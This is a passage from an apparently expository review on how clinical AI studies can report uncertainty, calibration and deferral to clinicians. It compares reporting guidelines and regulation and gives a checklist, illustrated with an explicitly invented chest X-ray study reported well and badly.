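| AI wrong | How often do they follow the error? | Do they catch it, and do they miss more than with no AI? |

An average over all four can hide large opposite effects. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63% to 65% with AI support. Accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was wrong. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call the two reliance errors misuse (following bad advice) and disuse (ignoring good advice).

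Studies should report missed and unnecessary treatments separately, since the respiratory study found that withholding predictions affected them differently. Clinicians should decide before a study begins how large a rise in missed treatments would be unacceptable.

**Workload.** Researchers should record the time per case, the extra tests ordered and the requests for a second opinion separately for cases where the AI abstains. Jabbour and colleagues reported a median total time of 20 minutes for the survey with withheld predictions and 19 minutes for the one without, but similar totals can hide extra time spent on the cases where the AI abstained.

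**Sample size.** Detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% with 80% power takes about 300 decisions per arm, counting only patients who need the treatment and whose prediction the AI would withhold. More are needed because decisions by the same clinician are correlated. With four such decisions per clinician and a correlation of 0.05 between them, each arm needs about 86 clinicians, or roughly 260 in total. Detecting a rise from 39% to 46% takes about 780 decisions per arm before adjusting for that correlation. Different clinicians' decisions about the same patient are also correlated, so researchers should check the final number by simulation and account for both clinician and patient in the analysis.

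Written cases are a safe way to start, because no patient is harmed if clinicians misread the signal. But written cases can't reproduce the time pressure and interruptions of a ward, so a signal that passes this test still needs a prospective trial that measures the same outcomes.

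## Writing and reviewing the report

Researchers can complete every item on the main checklist for clinical prediction models without telling readers how uncertain a model's prediction is for any one patient. The current guidelines mostly concern average performance, cover calibration unevenly, and contain almost nothing about deferral. Authors and reviewers therefore need a short list of their own.

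### What the guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what authors should report about a prediction model. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list for language models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 34 questions for judging how well researchers developed and tested a prediction model.

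| | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | One example of a performance measure | No item | One example of appropriate testing |
| Performance uncertainty | Confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Only among the limitations to discuss | A question on sample size |
| Patient-level uncertainty | No item | Consistency of outputs, for some tasks | No question |
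| Deferral | No item | Level of autonomy and human oversight | No question |

TRIPOD+AI asks authors to specify the performance measures they used, so a paper can comply even if its authors never checked calibration. PROBAST+AI is stricter, because a reviewer can mark a study down for omitting calibration. But a study can still get the best answer to all 34 PROBAST+AI questions without addressing patient-level uncertainty.

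TRIPOD-LLM mentions consistency of outputs as a detail of prompt design. It also lists consistency among the quality measures for long answers and summaries, but not for multiple-choice questions. It treats those as classification, for which it asks authors to report how they determined probabilities and thresholds. Gallifant and colleagues planned to update it regularly, so authors should check the current version.

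DECIDE-AI is a guideline for the first small studies of a decision support system in live use. Its 27 items came from a consensus process with 151 experts (Vasey, 2022). The guideline treats clinicians as study participants, so it suits reporting on when and why they depart from the AI's advice. The experts left out an item on users' trust because there was no accepted way to measure it. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for randomised trials, covers how people and the AI interact, the skills users need and the analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. Neither guideline has an item specifically on calibration, patient-level uncertainty or deferral.

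*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* appeared in September 2025. It extends STARD 2015, which is older than any of the AI guidelines and calls for the precision of accuracy estimates, a diagram of patient flow and an account of how researchers handled indeterminate results. An AI's "unsure" is an indeterminate result, so a diagnostic study that drops such cases without comment does not meet STARD 2015.

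### What regulators require

Reporting guidelines bind authors only as far as journals enforce them. Regulators deal with manufacturers instead. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, and manufacturers must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe circumstances that could affect accuracy. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output.

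These are legal duties, but none of the three articles specifically requires a confidence interval, a calibration check or an uncertainty estimate for each patient. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, so manufacturers should check which dates now apply.

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration generally consists of recommendations, and a manufacturer can meet the underlying law in another way. The confidence intervals that the agency expects in submissions describe uncertainty in average performance but not uncertainty for individual patients.

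### What to report, in order

Each item below comes with a check for the reviewer.

1. The decision the system supports, and who makes it. Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, split drug treatment for an irregular heartbeat into five linked decisions, from whether to give a drug to when to stop it. They point out that a model of how patients do under their usual care can't guide the choice between drugs, which requires a comparison of treatments for the same patient. The reviewer should check that the predicted outcome matches the decision.

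2. The uncertainty measure and its computation, including the formula, the number of refits or repeated runs, and the cases used for calibration. TRIPOD+AI asks for enough detail to make predictions for new patients, and authors should make it possible to calculate the uncertainty of those predictions too. A reviewer can ask for one patient's figure worked out in full. PROBAST+AI also asks whether resampling repeated every step of model development, a good question to put to any bootstrap interval.

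3. Calibration and error ranking, with confidence intervals. The results must come from patients who played no part in setting the threshold. Chung, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, describe a study in which pressure measurements of the ear revised an AI's low-confidence answers. Its researchers chose the best threshold on the same patients they used for evaluation, which tends to flatter the result.

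4. Results by site and patient group, with a count of patients left out. TRIPOD+AI asks for differences between hospitals only if the authors examined them. In one study that Chung and colleagues reviewed, the researchers excluded 152 of 1,632 ear records, for reasons that included severe swelling and indistinguishable disease. If a model were right about 90% of the other 1,480 records but only half of the excluded ones, its accuracy on all of them would be 86%. The reviewer should follow the numbers from eligible patients to analysed patients.

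5. The deferral rule, its costs and when the researchers fixed it. If the paper gives the costs, a reviewer can recompute the threshold with the extended version of Chow's rule. Authors should also show the results for a few other cost ratios, because hospitals will disagree about how bad an error is.

6. The answered share, next to every accuracy figure. The model's errors on answered and deferred cases should add up to its total errors.

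7. What happens to deferred cases: who sees them, how soon, whether they also see the AI's answer, and how often they are wrong. The reviewer should check whether clinicians really received a deferral message, as they did in the respiratory failure experiment.

8. For sequential systems, results for single steps and for whole episodes. The different endings should add up to the number of episodes that began, and confidence intervals should treat the patient as the unit.

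### A results paragraph that meets the list

The study below is invented.

> The system reads chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department and supports the decision to start antibiotics for pneumonia. Without it, every patient waits for a radiologist. One neural network estimates the risk of pneumonia, with temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 other patients. The chance of error is the risk itself if the answer is "no pneumonia", and 1 minus the risk if the answer is "pneumonia". Before the test, the researchers set the system to defer when this chance exceeded 15%, the sum of radiologists' error rate on uncertain cases in earlier data (11%) and the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error (1/25). Of 2,046 eligible patients, 46 had no agreed diagnosis, and the system deferred 31 of them. It answered 1,600 of the other 2,000 (80%) and was wrong about 64 (4.0%, interval 3.1 to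 5.1), including 40 of the 250 who had pneumonia. The estimated chance of error averaged 3.6% for answered cases and 26% for deferred ones, where the AI would have been wrong about 112 of 400 (28%). The AUROC for errors was 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84). Radiologists read the deferred X-rays after a median of 38 minutes. They saw a deferral message but not the AI's answer, and were wrong about 44 (11.0%, 8.3 to 14.4). Other radiologists read all 2,000 X-rays without AI and made 130 errors, including 56 missed pneumonias. The combined system made 108 errors, including 58 missed pneumonias. With an error costing as much as 25 reviews, the total cost, measured in reviews, was 3,100 for the combined system, 4,400 for the AI alone and 5,250 for radiologists alone.

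A small table can hold the results by site and age:

| | Patients | Answered | Wrong among answered | Wrong in total, after radiologists read the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplied training data | 1,200 | 82% | 3.5% (2.5–4.8) | 4.8% |
| New hospital | 800 | 77% | 4.9% (3.4–6.9) | 6.4% |
| Aged 80 or under | 1,700 | 84% | 3.2% (2.4–4.3) | 4.2% |
| Over 80 | 300 | 60% | 10.0% (6.4–15.3) | 12.0% |

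A hospital can use these figures. The system cuts the number of X-rays that radiologists read from 2,000 to 400 and reduces total errors, but not missed pneumonias. It is much less reliable for patients over 80, even when it is confident. Based on the study's own costs, it would be worth sending all X-rays of patients over 80 to a radiologist if radiologists misread fewer than 6% of the ones the AI now answers.

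An agent that questions patients and orders tests would need a few more sentences, such as these:

> Of 500 episodes, 350 ended in the right diagnosis, 40 in a wrong one (8.0%, 5.9 to 10.7), 85 in a hand-over and 25 at the six-step limit. The agent chose an acceptable action at 2,208 of 2,400 steps (92%). It handed over 72 of the 100 patients who needed a clinician, 11 of them late, and 13 patients who did not need one. After the history, its stated confidence averaged 60% and its leading diagnosis was right in 58% of episodes. At the final diagnosis, its stated confidence averaged 97% and 90% of diagnoses were right.

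A reader who saw only the step-level figure of 92% would not know that the agent failed to hand over 28 of the 100 patients who needed a clinician.

### The same study, badly reported

> In a study of 2,000 patients at two hospitals (a), the AI achieved an accuracy of 96.0% (b) with well-calibrated confidence (c). It referred uncertain cases (d) to radiologists, who provided a safety net (e). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the hospitals (p = 0.18) (f).

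Every number in this version is correct. A reviewer should still send it back.

| Mark | Fault |
|---|---|
| a | The 46 patients with no agreed diagnosis have disappeared, and so has the decision the AI is meant to support. |
| b | The 96.0% applies only to the 1,600 answered cases. Accuracy on all 2,000 is 91.2% for the AI and 94.6% for the combined system. There is no interval, and no sign that the AI missed 16% of the pneumonias among the patients it answered. |
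| c | There is no formula, no calibration result and no error ranking. |
| d | The threshold, the costs and the share of deferred cases are all missing. |
| e | The radiologists were wrong about 44 of the 400 deferred cases, and readers can't tell how long patients waited. |
| f | A non-significant difference doesn't show that the hospitals are alike. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, so the error rate at the new hospital could be twice as high. The results by age are missing. |

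The fault marked (b) is the easiest to miss, so reviewers should look for the answered share first.

### Space, workload and false reassurance

The example of a single-decision system takes about 300 words and one table, which is manageable in a full paper but too long for an abstract. An abstract could give the share of cases the system answered, its error rate on those cases with an interval, and clinicians' error rate on the deferred cases. The DECIDE-AI experts, who heard complaints about length, recommended moving detail to supplements and repositories. They also accepted that authors can satisfy an item by stating that they didn't do the analysis and explaining why.

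Another checklist would probably be a mistake. Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues found 46 tools for reporting or appraising clinical AI studies in a search that ended in April 2024 (*Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*). Of these, 26 were reporting guides and only two assessed risk of bias. Authors can instead add the eight items to sections already listed in TRIPOD+AI. The decision belongs under the model's intended purpose, error ranking under performance measures, and the deferral rule next to any classification threshold.

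The burden on clinicians depends more on the deferral rule than on the reporting. Clinicians don't need to see an AUROC for errors, and the screen in the example only has to show that a radiologist will read the X-ray. The 400 deferred cases do take time, and a hospital can plan for them only if the paper reports them. The burden on researchers is more serious, because the example needs a second group of radiologists to read 2,000 X-rays. A small team developing a first model can't be expected to pay for that, but it can test calibration and error ranking on stored cases and state that no clinician has used the signal. Marconi and Cabitza argue that external validation and uncertainty analysis should no longer be left to researchers' discretion. That seems right for studies that propose letting an AI answer some cases alone, but too strict for early development work.

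The hardest objection to answer is that uncertainty reporting can falsely reassure readers. The system in the example made high-confidence errors on 64 patients, and a page of careful statistics could make readers forget them. The interval from 3.1% to 5.1% also might not hold at a third hospital. Researchers can try several uncertainty measures and report only the one that worked best.

Researchers can prevent some of this by registering the measure and the threshold before the test, stating what each interval leaves out, and describing a few of the confident errors in detail. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality, and neither are the eight items here, so editors should not treat a complete report as proof of a good study. But leaving uncertainty out is no safer. A reader who sees only "96.0%" is more likely to trust the AI too much than one who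 also sees that its confident answers were wrong for one in ten patients over 80.
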